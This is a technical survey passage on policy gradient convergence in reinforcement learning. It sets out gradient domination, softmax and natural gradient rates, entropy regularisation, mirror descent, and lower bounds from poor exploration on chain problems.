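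More curvature speeds up convergence. If $F$ is strongly concave in the visits, so that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Expected reward is linear in the visits, so it gets only the $1/k$ rate from their theorem. The common practice of adding an entropy bonus to the reward also relies on curvature. The bonus rewards randomness in the choice of actions, summed along the trajectory, and Belomestny and colleagues note that it is strictly concave as a function of the occupancy measure. The regularised problem therefore has exactly one optimal occupancy measure, whereas the original may have many.

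The argument requires the utility to be concave in the visitation distribution. Barakat and colleagues use the same algorithm for concave and non-concave utilities, but for non-concave ones they prove only that the gradient becomes small.

### One policy for several possible environments

Convexity in the visits also assumes a single environment. Often the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the designer wants a policy that does well across the plausible ones. In *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) estimate a probability distribution over environments from data and minimise a risk measure of the loss under that distribution, such as the average loss or the average over the worst cases.

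Each environment has its own occupancy polytope. With two environments, a policy corresponds to a pair of occupancy measures, and the division formula must return the same action probabilities from both measures. This condition equates two ratios and is not linear. Wang and colleagues point out that the set of permissible pairs is then no longer convex.

This can go badly wrong in the two-state process if we add a second environment with the controls reversed. Choosing "right" there takes the agent left and choosing "left" takes it right, while the costs of staying and crossing are the same. We then average the occupancy measures of always choosing left and always choosing right. To produce this midpoint in the normal environment, a policy must choose right with probability 0.12 in the left state and 0.92 in the right state, as before. In the reversed environment those probabilities must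 be 0.88 and 0.08, so no single policy produces the midpoint in both.

Non-convexity of the set doesn't by itself prove that bad stationary points exist, as the sigmoid example shows, but here they do. Suppose the normal environment has probability 0.75 and the objective is the average cost. Always choosing right costs $0.75\times1.2+0.25\times5.4=2.25$, while always choosing left costs 4.35. At always-left, the slopes in $p$ and $q$ are 8.28 and −0.48 in the normal environment and 0.36 and 15.84 in the reversed one, where choosing right in the right state means leaving a place that costs nothing. The average slopes are 6.3 and 3.6. Both are positive, so every small permitted change raises the average cost, and gradient descent stays at nearly twice the cost of a policy it could represent. This happens even though the agent has a separate probability for each state and the starting distribution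 covers both states, which was enough to remove the trap in a single environment.

The problem has the same cause as before. If we treat the environment as part of the state, there are four states: left and right, each with normal or reversed controls. The policy can't see which environment it is in, so it must use the same probability in two different states, just as the one-parameter policy had to. DeWeese and Qu place the original example in this family, along with teams whose members see only part of the situation. An agent with a memory could avoid this constraint, since it would learn from a single move whether the controls were reversed.

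More data also helps. In the example, always-left stops being a stationary point once the probability of the normal environment exceeds about 0.97, because the small gain from staying right in that environment then outweighs the large loss in the other. More generally, Wang and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point for a fixed distribution over environments, but they prove that their method approaches the global optimum if the agent keeps collecting data and the distribution concentrates on the true environment. This result requires a local invertibility assumption like the one above.

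## Convergence proofs for policies that can represent every behaviour

The hidden convexity argument rules out suboptimal stationary points for the direct parameterisation, but it relies on a Lipschitz assumption that fails for the softmax. The proofs that cover the softmax start from the performance difference lemma, and many give explicit step counts. All assume exact gradients, and nearly all assume a finite problem with a separate parameter for every state-action pair. We write $n_S$ and $n_A$ for the numbers of states and actions, and $M$ for the distribution mismatch coefficient.

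### Gradient domination from the performance difference lemma

Apply the lemma to an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the current policy $\pi$. The optimal policy's actions can't have a higher average advantage than the best action in each state, so

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a|s)A^\pi(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

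The weights here are the optimal policy's visits, and the gradient contains the current policy's visits. Advantages average to zero under $\pi$, so the maximum in each state is never negative. We can therefore swap one set of weights for the other if we multiply by their largest ratio:

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho}{d^\pi_\mu}\right\|_\infty\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

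With the direct parameterisation, the derivative of $V^\pi(\mu)$ with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ is $d^\pi_\mu(s)Q^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose we move from $\pi$ towards some other policy $\bar\pi$. The first-order gain is largest if $\bar\pi$ always picks the action with the highest advantage, and that gain is exactly the sum above divided by $1-\gamma$. Call it $G(\pi)$. Finally, $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, because the first step of each episode already contributes that much. Hence

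$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\,G(\pi).$$

This inequality gave a bound of 4.95 for the always-left policy in the first two-state example, where the true gap is 4. All of the slack comes from the first inequality. The optimal policy has to cross from left to right once, and under always-left that move has an advantage of −0.95, which the bound replaces with zero.

Projected gradient ascent takes a gradient step on the action probabilities, then moves to the nearest point at which they are valid probabilities again. Agarwal and colleagues combine gradient domination with the standard result that this method finds nearly stationary points. With step size $(1-\gamma)^3/(2\gamma n_A)$, the best policy found in $T$ steps is within $\epsilon$ of optimal whenever

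$$T>\frac{64\,\gamma\, n_S n_A M^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2}.$$

Three of the six factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ come from the smoothness constant, $2\gamma n_A/(1-\gamma)^3$, which limits the step size. Two more come from squaring the domination inequality, and the last comes from the range of possible values.

The dependence on $\epsilon$ is looser than it needs to be. The averaging argument behind it doesn't use the fact that little rise in value remains once the policy is good. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, starts from the same two ingredients and follows the gap $\delta_k$ from step to step. Each step closes at least a constant times $\delta_{k+1}^2$, so $1/\delta_k$ grows roughly linearly and the gap shrinks like $1/k$:

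$$V^*(\mu)-V^{(k)}(\mu)\;\le\;\frac{128\,n_S n_A M^2}{(1-\gamma)^5\,k}.$$

This version assumes $\rho=\mu$, and evaluating the policy from another starting distribution multiplies the bound by a further factor of $\max_s\rho(s)/\mu(s)$. The bound has the same order in $k$ as the one Zhang and colleagues obtained from hidden convexity, but its proof doesn't use a change of variables.

### Why the softmax needs another proof

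The derivative with respect to a softmax score is proportional to the product of the state's share of visits, the action's probability and the action's advantage. An excellent action that the policy almost never takes still produces a large first-order gain in the direct parameterisation, but its small probability shrinks the softmax derivative. As a result, no fixed constant makes the domination inequality hold for every policy under the softmax.

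A policy can be far from optimal and still have a very small gradient. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a three-action bandit whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the policy chooses the best action with probability $2\varepsilon$ and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two, its expected reward is $1-2\varepsilon$ below the optimum, but its gradient has length at most $3\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shortfall is 0.998 out of a possible 1, and the gradient's length is about 0.0024.

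None of this creates a suboptimal stationary point at finite scores. Softmax probabilities are positive whenever the scores are finite, so if $\mu$ gives every state positive probability, the gradient can be zero only if every advantage is zero. By the performance difference lemma, every policy would then have the same value. The tabular softmax objective therefore has no finite stationary points in any problem where policies differ in value.

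A softmax policy can approach a deterministic policy only as its parameters go to infinity. The gradient then tends to zero, whether the deterministic policy is good or bad, because the chosen actions have advantages near zero and the others have probabilities near zero. A problem with ten states and two actions in each has 1,024 deterministic policies, and a convergence proof has to show that gradient ascent doesn't converge to one of the bad ones.

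### Convergence in the limit

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the value converges to the optimal value from every state, provided that $\mu(s)>0$ for every state and the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$. Their proof is by contradiction and uses the dynamics of the algorithm as well as the shape of the objective.

The proof first shows that the value never falls in any state. In each state, the update is a small gradient step on the average of the current advantages, so the new policy's actions have a non-negative average advantage under the old policy. The result then follows from the performance difference lemma. Since values are also bounded, $V^{(t)}(s)$ and $Q^{(t)}(s,a)$ both converge.

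Now suppose the limit is not optimal. Then in some state $s$ there is an action $a_+$ whose limiting action value exceeds the limiting value of the state, so its advantage eventually stays above some positive number. The state's share of visits also stays above a positive number, because $\mu(s)>0$. The gradient tends to zero because the objective is smooth and bounded, so the remaining factor in the derivative, the probability of $a_+$, must tend to zero.

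But the score of $a_+$ keeps rising because its advantage is positive, so the action's probability can go to zero only if other scores in the state rise much faster. The actions with those scores must have limiting advantages of zero, since the policy ends up choosing them all the time. If one of them falls behind $a_+$ late in the run, it stays behind, because $a_+$ then has both the higher probability and the higher advantage. The ones that stay more probable than $a_+$ forever together take all the probability in the limit, so the sum of their scores must go to infinity.

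The contradiction arises because the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero in every state. The contribution of $a_+$ is positive. By comparison, actions that are worse than average in the limit contribute almost nothing because their scores go to minus infinity, and so do the actions that $a_+$ has overtaken, because their advantages vanish. The contribution of the leading actions must therefore be negative. The rate of change of the sum of their scores is a positive multiple of this contribution, so the sum falls at every late step, even though it has to go to infinity.

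The proof gives no rate because it doesn't establish when "late" begins. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states, and later lower bounds confirmed this. Agarwal and colleagues also left open whether the condition on $\mu$ is necessary. Mei and colleagues answered this with a problem in which ascent fails when $\mu$ leaves out a state.

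### A barrier against small probabilities

If small action probabilities cause the trouble, one remedy is to penalise them. Agarwal and colleagues add a log barrier to the objective:

$$L_\lambda(\theta)=V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)+\frac{\lambda}{n_S n_A}\sum_{s,a}\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

The added term goes to minus infinity as any probability goes to zero. Its effect on the gradient is easy to see:

$$\frac{\partial L_\lambda}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{\partial V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}+\frac{\lambda}{n_S}\left(\frac{1}{n_A}-\pi_\theta(a|s)\right).$$

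The first term is the derivative without the barrier, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the product of the state's share of visits, the action's probability and its advantage. Suppose the gradient of $L_\lambda$ has length at most $\lambda/(2n_Sn_A)$, and take any action with a positive advantage. The first term is then positive, so the second can't be large, which forces $\pi_\theta(a|s)\ge 1/(2n_A)$. In other words, near a stationary point of the penalised objective every action that would be an improvement already has a decent probability. We can now divide by that probability without harm, and find that the advantage is at most $2\lambda/(\mu(s)n_S)$. The performance difference lemma finishes the proof:

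$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{2\lambda M}{1-\gamma}.$$

A smaller $\lambda$ gives a better final policy but requires a smaller gradient, and so more steps. The choice $\lambda=\epsilon(1-\gamma)/(2M)$ balances the two, and gradient ascent then finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal in at most

$$\frac{320\,n_S^2n_A^2M^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2}$$

steps. This is polynomial in everything, from any starting parameters. Plain softmax ascent has no such guarantee.

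Practitioners more often add an entropy bonus, which penalises small probabilities much less strongly. Entropy stays between 0 and $\log n_A$ however small a probability gets. In a problem with one state and two actions, one of which has probability 0.001, the barrier's derivative with respect to the rare action's score is about $0.5\lambda$, while that of an entropy bonus with the same coefficient is about $0.007\lambda$. The entropy derivative is small because, like that of the reward term, it contains a factor of the action probability, which is offset only by a logarithm. Agarwal and colleagues therefore doubted that an entropy bonus could give a polynomial rate.

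### A rate for the unpenalised softmax

Mei and colleagues went back to plain softmax ascent and let the constant in the domination inequality depend on the policy. In a bandit with best action $a^*$, the derivative with respect to the score of $a^*$ is the probability of $a^*$ times the gap to the optimum. The whole gradient is at least as long as one of its components, so

$$\|\nabla V(\theta)\|\;\ge\;\pi_\theta(a^*)\,\big(V^*-V(\theta)\big).$$

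That is the entire proof. With rewards between 0 and 1 the objective is 5/2-smooth, and a step size of 2/5 raises the value by at least a fifth of the squared gradient. If $c$ is the smallest probability that $a^*$ has at any point in the run, the reciprocal of the gap grows as in Xiao's argument, and after $t$ steps

$$V^*-V(\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

This bound is useful only because $c$ is positive. By the asymptotic theorem, the probability of $a^*$ tends to 1, and a sequence of positive numbers that tends to 1 has a positive minimum. The rate therefore depends on the earlier proof, which doesn't show how small $c$ might be. If the starting policy is uniform over $K$ actions, however, $c$ is at least $1/K$ and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$.

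For a decision process with several states, the same steps lead to

$$V^*(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{16\,n_S}{c^2(1-\gamma)^6\,t}\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\mu}{\mu}\right\|_\infty^2\left\|\frac1\mu\right\|_\infty,$$

where $c$ is now the smallest probability given to the optimal action in any state at any time. No formula for $c$ in terms of the problem and the starting point accompanies the theorem. "Convergence at rate $1/t$" is correct here, but it can mislead, since everything difficult about the problem is inside $c$.

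An experiment in the same paper shows how $c$ can fall during a run. The three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, gradient ascent is close to the optimum after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps to leave the neighbourhood of the second-best action. At the start of this slow run both good actions have large advantages, but the second-best action is five times as probable as the best, so its score rises more than four times as fast. It soon takes most of the probability. The best action's score then rises slowly, because its gradient is an advantage of only about 0.1 multiplied by a small probability.

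The $1/t$ rate can't be improved for this algorithm. Mei and colleagues prove that, for step sizes up to 1, the gap in a bandit is eventually at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the best action and the next best. They prove a similar bound for every decision process. Near the optimum the gradient is at most proportional to the gap, so each step reduces the gap by at most an amount proportional to its square. The restriction on the step size matters. Xiao's survey credits a 2021 follow-up by Mei and colleagues with a linear rate, meaning that the gap shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The follow-up uses how smoothness and gradient domination vary with the policy, though the constants can again be very large.

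### What entropy regularisation buys

An entropy bonus does help, and by more than Agarwal and colleagues had expected. The regularised objective is

$$\tilde V^\pi(\rho)=V^\pi(\rho)+\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\rho(s)\,H\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities in a state and the temperature $\tau>0$ sets the size of the bonus. Mei and colleagues proved that softmax gradient ascent closes the gap in this objective at a linear rate, proportional to $e^{-Ct}$, if $\mu$ covers every state.

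In a bandit the regularised optimum is the softmax of $r/\tau$, which is reached at finite scores $\theta=r/\tau$, up to a constant added to all of them. The vector $\tau\theta-r$, with its average subtracted, measures the distance to that optimum, and each step of size $\eta$ multiplies its length by at most

$$1-\tau\eta\,\min_a\pi_\theta(a).$$

The regularised optimum gives every action a positive probability, so the smallest action probability stays bounded away from zero throughout the run and the contraction never stalls. Without regularisation, the smallest probability goes to zero as the policy approaches the optimum.

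For general decision processes, entropy regularisation strengthens the domination inequality, so the gradient is at least a constant times the *square root* of the gap. When the gap is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, so the gradient near the optimum is far larger than in the unregularised problem. Entropy is usually justified as an aid to exploration, but these results use exact gradients, so the speed-up comes from making the objective easier to maximise, not from gathering better data.

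The algorithm converges to the optimum of the regularised problem, which can lose up to $\tau\log n_A/(1-\gamma)$ in true value because entropy is at most $\log n_A$ per step. Lowering $\tau$ reduces this loss but slows convergence. Consider a two-action bandit with rewards 1 and 0, and the largest step size the lemma allows, $\eta=1/\tau$. At $\tau=1$, the regularised optimum picks the worse action 27% of the time, and near it the error shrinks by at least 27% per step. At $\tau=0.1$, it picks the worse action only 0.0045% of the time, but the guaranteed shrinkage is also 0.0045% per step. Convergence is still linear, but the bound guarantees a reduction by a factor of $e$ only about every 22,000 steps.

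Mei and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the bias, both for bandits. The first is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most probable, then switch the bonus off. The $5/(c^2t)$ bound then applies with $c$ at least $1/K$. The initial phase takes on the order of $e^{1/\tau}$ steps, and deciding when to end it requires either knowing how far apart the rewards are or using a rule of thumb. The second is to lower $\tau$ in proportion to $1/\log t$. They have only a partial result for this method, because the smallest action probability again goes to zero as $\tau$ does.

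In *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extend the linear rate from tabular policies to log-linear policies with continuous states and actions, in the idealised limit of infinitely small steps. They assume that the features can represent the regularised action values of every policy exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state. The gradient is then a matrix times the difference between the current parameters and the parameters that represent the current action values. The tabular proof keeps that matrix from degenerating by bounding each action's probability separately, which is impossible when every parameter affects every action. Chen and colleagues instead use features for which the entropy penalty goes to infinity as the parameters do. Since the objective only improves during training, the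 parameters must stay in a bounded region. Some reasonable features, such as the piecewise-linear "hat" functions common in numerical analysis, lack this property.

### The natural policy gradient

All these proofs work around the factor $\pi_\theta(a|s)$. The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, removes it. The method multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix,

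$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)^\top\big],\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,F(\theta)^\dagger\,\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho).$$

The matrix measures how much the policy changes when the parameters change. Where the softmax is nearly flat, a large change in the scores hardly affects the policy, so the method takes a correspondingly large step.

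To see what the update does in the tabular case, read it as a linear regression. The vector $F^\dagger\nabla V$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the weights $w$ that best predict the advantage $A(s,a)$ from the features $\nabla\log\pi(a|s)$, in the least-squares sense. For a table of scores, the prediction with weights $w$ is

$$w_{s,a}-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,w_{s,a'}.$$

Setting $w=A$ makes the sum vanish, because advantages average to zero, and the prediction is then perfect. So the natural gradient simply adds the advantages to the scores:

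$$\theta_{s,a}\leftarrow\theta_{s,a}+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A^\pi(s,a),\qquad \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)=\pi(a|s)\,\frac{e^{\eta A^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)}}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights update, a classical method for choosing repeatedly among options, in which each option's weight grows exponentially with its payoff. Both the visitation share and the action probability have dropped out.

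Agarwal and colleagues give a short proof that the update converges fast. Write $\pi_t$ for the policy after $t$ steps, starting from the uniform policy, and $V_t$, $A_t$ and $Z_t$ for the corresponding quantities. Taking logarithms in the update expresses each advantage through consecutive policies:

$$A_t(s,a)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\,\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\,Z_t(s)}{\pi_t(a|s)}.$$

Substitute this into the performance difference lemma for $\pi_{t+1}$ against $\pi_t$, from an arbitrary starting distribution $\nu$. The result is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is non-negative, plus an average of $\log Z_t$, which is also non-negative because the exponential function is convex. Dropping the divergence leaves

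$$V_{t+1}(\nu)-V_t(\nu)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\log Z_t(s)\;\ge\;0.$$

So every step improves the policy from every starting distribution. Now substitute the same expression into the lemma for $\pi^*$ against $\pi_t$. With $d^*$ for the optimal policy's visitation distribution from $\rho$,

$$V^*(\rho)-V_t(\rho)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})+\log Z_t(s)\big].$$

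Add this up over $T$ steps. The divergences cancel in pairs and leave at most $\log n_A$, the divergence from the uniform policy. The improvement inequality holds for any $\nu$, so we may choose $\nu=d^*$, and it bounds each $\log Z_t$ term by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times a rise in value. Those rises also cancel in pairs, and their total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The value never falls, so the final gap is no larger than the average one:

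$$V^*(\rho)-V_T(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{\log n_A}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}.$$

If $\eta\ge(1-\gamma)^2\log n_A$, the first term is no larger than the second, so the method is within $\epsilon$ of optimal after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ iterations.

This bound does not depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the mismatch coefficient. The proof does not use smoothness, so the step size $\eta$ has no upper limit. As $\eta$ grows, the update approaches policy iteration, the classical algorithm that switches every state to its best action at once.

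The mismatch coefficient disappears because each step uses the full advantage in every state, however rarely the policy visits it. The exact-gradient setting assumes these advantages are known. An agent that learns from its own trajectories has to estimate them, and it can't do this for states it never visits, so its samples still need to cover the state space.

### A bandit against the clock

The difference between the two updates is easiest to measure in the two-action bandit with rewards 1 and 0. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action, and let the scores move continuously with velocity equal to the gradient or natural gradient. The policy depends only on the difference between the two scores, $x=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

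Under the ordinary gradient, one score rises at speed $p(1-p)$ and the other falls at the same speed, so $x$ grows at $2p(1-p)$ and $p$ itself at $2p^2(1-p)^2$. Under the natural gradient the scores move at the speed of their advantages, $1-p$ and $-p$, so $x$ grows at exactly 1. Integrating from $p_0$ to ½ gives

$$T_{\text{natural}}=\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0},\qquad T_{\text{softmax}}=T_{\text{natural}}+\frac12\left(\frac1{p_0}-\frac1{1-p_0}\right).$$

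| Starting probability of the better action | Softmax gradient, time to reach ½ | Natural gradient, time to reach ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 500,013 | 13.8 |

If the good action's initial probability $p_0$ is ten times smaller, softmax policy gradient takes about ten times as long, while natural policy gradient takes 2.3 units of time longer. The unit of time is arbitrary because either method could use a larger step size, but rescaling time by a constant cannot turn growth proportional to $1/p_0$ into logarithmic growth.

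The equations are symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so getting from ½ to 0.99 takes as long as getting from 0.01 to ½. A softmax run therefore ends slowly for the same reason it starts slowly. Late in the run, the gap is about $1/(2t)$, consistent with the lower bound of Mei and colleagues, while the natural gradient's gap shrinks like $e^{-t}$.

That exponential decay also exposes the $1/T$ bound for the natural gradient as pessimistic, at least for bandits.

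### Mirror descent and linear rates

The natural gradient belongs to a family of methods called policy mirror descent. In each state, they choose the next action probabilities by trading off expected action value against distance from the current policy:

$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot|s)=\arg\max_{p}\Big\{\eta_k\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)-D\big(p,\pi_k(\cdot|s)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which a convex function exceeds its tangent. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta_kQ}$ and renormalises. This is the natural policy gradient update, since $Q$ and $A$ differ by a constant within a state. If $D$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, the method adds $\eta_kQ$ to the probabilities and projects the result onto the probability simplex.

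The latter is projected gradient ascent without the visitation weights, yet Xiao proves that it needs no more iterations than the natural gradient, namely $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ with a large enough step size. He concludes that the choice of divergence makes little difference and that the speed comes from rescaling each state's update to cancel its visitation weight. This corrects the impression left by the bandit example, where there is only one state and the whole improvement seems to come from the way the softmax is rescaled.

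Xiao also shows that increasing the step size geometrically, by a factor of $1/\gamma$ each time, gives a linear rate for the unregularised problem. With $\rho=\mu$ the number of iterations is at most

$$\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

The dependence on $\epsilon$ is now only logarithmic, but the mismatch coefficient has returned. The coefficient equals 1 if $\rho$ is the long-run distribution of states under the optimal policy, but nobody knows that distribution in advance, and it may assign some states zero probability. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) removes the coefficient for the whole family and keeps a linear rate that doesn't depend on the size of the problem.

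Other methods also converge linearly. According to Xiao's survey, Cen and colleagues proved a linear rate for the natural gradient with entropy regularisation, Khodadadian and colleagues for an adaptive step size without regularisation, and Bhandari and Russo for several methods that search for the best step size at each iteration. The unregularised methods let the step size become very large, which brings them closer to policy iteration, which already converges linearly in a finite problem with known action values. These results are reassuring about the geometry of the problem, but in the setting where they hold exactly, one could also run policy iteration.

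### The bounds in numbers

As an example, suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, a target accuracy of $\epsilon=0.1$, and a mismatch coefficient of 10, the largest value possible with a uniform starting distribution.

| Method and source of the bound | Bound on iterations | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient (Agarwal and colleagues) | $64\gamma n_Sn_AM^2/((1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2)$ | $1.2\times10^{13}$ |
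| Projected gradient (Xiao) | $128\,n_Sn_AM^2/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon)$ | $2.6\times10^{11}$ |
| Softmax with log barrier (Agarwal and colleagues) | $320\,n_S^2n_A^2M^2/((1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2)$ | $1.3\times10^{15}$ |
| Plain softmax (Mei and colleagues) | $16\,n_SM^2\max_s(1/\mu(s))/(c^2(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon)$ | $1.6\times10^{12}/c^2$ |
| Natural gradient (Agarwal and colleagues) | $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ | 2,000 |
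| Mirror descent, growing steps (Xiao) | $M\log(2/((1-\gamma)\epsilon))/(1-\gamma)$ | 530 |

These figures are upper bounds, not measured speeds, so the factor of nearly six billion in the natural gradient's favour does not show that it converges that much faster. The two entries for projected gradient ascent, for example, describe the same algorithm with the same step size, and they differ by a factor of 45 because one proof is tighter than the other.

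The two-state example from the start of the report, with $\gamma=0.9$ and an even starting split, shows how loose the bounds can be. For projected gradient ascent started from always-left with the theorem's step size, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues is 75 billion steps to reach an accuracy of 0.1 from the left state. Integrating the equations of motion gives about 17,000 steps, most of them spent learning to stay in the right state and then to cross over to it. The natural gradient's bound is 2,000 iterations. Starting from the uniform policy with a very large step size, it needs only two, first learning to stay put in both states and then to cross from the left. The natural gradient still needs far fewer steps, but the ratio is in the thousands, compared with tens of millions for the bounds, and depends heavily on the step sizes.

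## Lower bounds from poor exploration and from slow learning

Most of the difficulty of plain softmax ascent enters its known bound through a constant $c$, for which nobody has a formula. Experiments show that $c$ can become small. In the three-armed bandit of Mei and colleagues, gradient ascent stayed near the wrong action for more than 7,000 steps. But one slow run doesn't show how the delay grows with the size of the problem, or whether another step size would have avoided it. Both questions can be answered with a lower bound, which is a proof that, on a family of problems with one of each size, a method needs at least a certain number of steps on each problem for every step size in a stated range.

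The two best-known lower bounds in this field apply to particular algorithms. Both hold even with exact gradients, though anyone who can compute them could instead find the optimal policy quickly by policy iteration. The bounds therefore show that gradient ascent can be slow even on easy problems.

### A chain with one reward at the end

Agarwal and colleagues use a row of $H+2$ states, $s_0$ to $s_{H+1}$, with four actions in each. One action leads a step forward and the other three lead a step back. The only reward is 1 for choosing the forward action in the last state. The agent always starts in $s_0$, the discount factor is $H/(H+1)$, and the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If the forward action has a probability between 0 and ¼ in every state, then

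$$\|\nabla V^\pi(s_0)\|\le 3^{-H/4},\qquad V^*(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)\ \ge\ \frac{H+1}{8}-\frac{(H+1)^2}{3^H}.$$

The bound on the left also holds for higher derivatives, up to order $H/(40\log 2H)-1$. Choosing the starting policy in advance doesn't help, because the least likely of four actions has probability at most ¼, and the designer of the chain can make that action the forward one.

For $H=600$, the gradient's norm is less than $10^{-71}$, yet the policy's value is more than 75 below the optimum of about 221. We need a chain this long because the theorem applies to the first derivative only when $H \geq 562$, and to the second only when $H \geq 900$. Exploration is poor in much shorter chains too. Under the uniform policy, an agent that leaves $s_0$ has probability $2/(3^{H+1}-1)$ of reaching the far end before returning to $s_0$, which is about one in five billion for $H=20$.

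The derivative for each state is the product of how often the agent visits it and the action values there. The agent often visits states near the start, but its actions there hardly affect the chance of a reward. Its actions matter much more near the end, but it almost never gets there. Under the uniform policy, visits to $s_i$ shrink like $3^{-i}$ and the chance of reaching the end from $s_i$ shrinks like $3^{-(H-i)}$. The product is therefore of order $3^{-H}$ at every state, so no state has a large enough derivative for learning to start quickly.

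A small gradient makes learning slow. Suppose every forward probability starts at ⅛. To leave the region that the theorem covers, at least one of them has to rise to ¼, and each step moves the policy by at most the step size times $10^{-71}$. With a step size of 1 or less, that takes more than $10^{70}$ steps. A computer that stores ⅛ to sixteen digits would round each step to zero, so in practice the policy would never leave the region. Methods that use curvature to escape saddle points do not help when the second derivatives are also exponentially small.

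Bhandari and Russo describe a similar chain in which always moving left is a local minimum of the cost, even though the policy class is complete. Each period costs 1 in the leftmost state, 0 in the rightmost and 2 in every state between, and the agent starts in the leftmost state. As in the two-state example with training only on the left, the always-left policy never visits the other states, and a single step to the right only raises the cost. They point out that earlier examples had shown only small gradients, not true local optima.

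This is consistent with the polynomial upper bounds for the direct parameterisation. Those bounds contain the distribution mismatch coefficient, which is infinite here because training starts in one state and the optimal policy visits every state. A sharper version of the inequality uses the ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the current policy's visits, which is finite but exponential in $H$, so neither version gives a useful guarantee here.

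The bound for the natural policy gradient has no such coefficient. With exact advantages, the method gets within 1 of the optimal value on the 600-step chain in at most about 722,000 iterations. But those include the advantages in states near the far end, which an agent learning from its own trajectories would almost never reach.

### Getting the agent to the other states

Agarwal and colleagues stress that algorithms designed for exploration, such as E³ and R-MAX (both from about 2002), solve the chain in polynomial time. R-MAX plans as if any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, which steers it toward those actions. The 600-step chain has 2,408 state-action pairs, none more than 601 moves away. A learner that could rely on the moves being deterministic could try every pair in fewer than 1.5 million moves.

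Policy gradient methods can instead get coverage from the choice of starting states. If training starts in a uniformly random state of the chain, the mismatch coefficient is at most 602 and the polynomial bounds apply. Kakade and Langford recommended this kind of exploratory restart in 2002. Bhandari and Russo note that many applied papers rely on it, either with explicit restarts or with some form of continual learning that widens the set of training states. Explicit restarts are easy in a simulator that can begin anywhere, but a physical robot has to travel to each starting state, so it still faces the original exploration problem.

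Some analyses assume that every policy eventually visits every state. *Curious Explorer* (2021), which proposes an exploration strategy with guarantees, argues that this assumption removes the exploration problem and rarely holds in practice. The assumption is also too weak to prevent exponentially small gradients. On the chain, a policy that goes forward a fifth of the time has such a gradient even though it eventually visits every state.

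*PC-PG* (2020) uses the agent's own experience to construct the good starting distribution that the earlier guarantees of Agarwal and colleagues assumed. The algorithm keeps a policy cover, a mixture of the policies it has learned so far, and starts the next round from the states that this mixture visits. It also adds a bonus to the reward in states that the cover reaches poorly. The inner loop is the natural policy gradient. On the chain, the first policies would cover the first few states, and the bonus would then lead the next policy to the states just beyond them, extending the cover.

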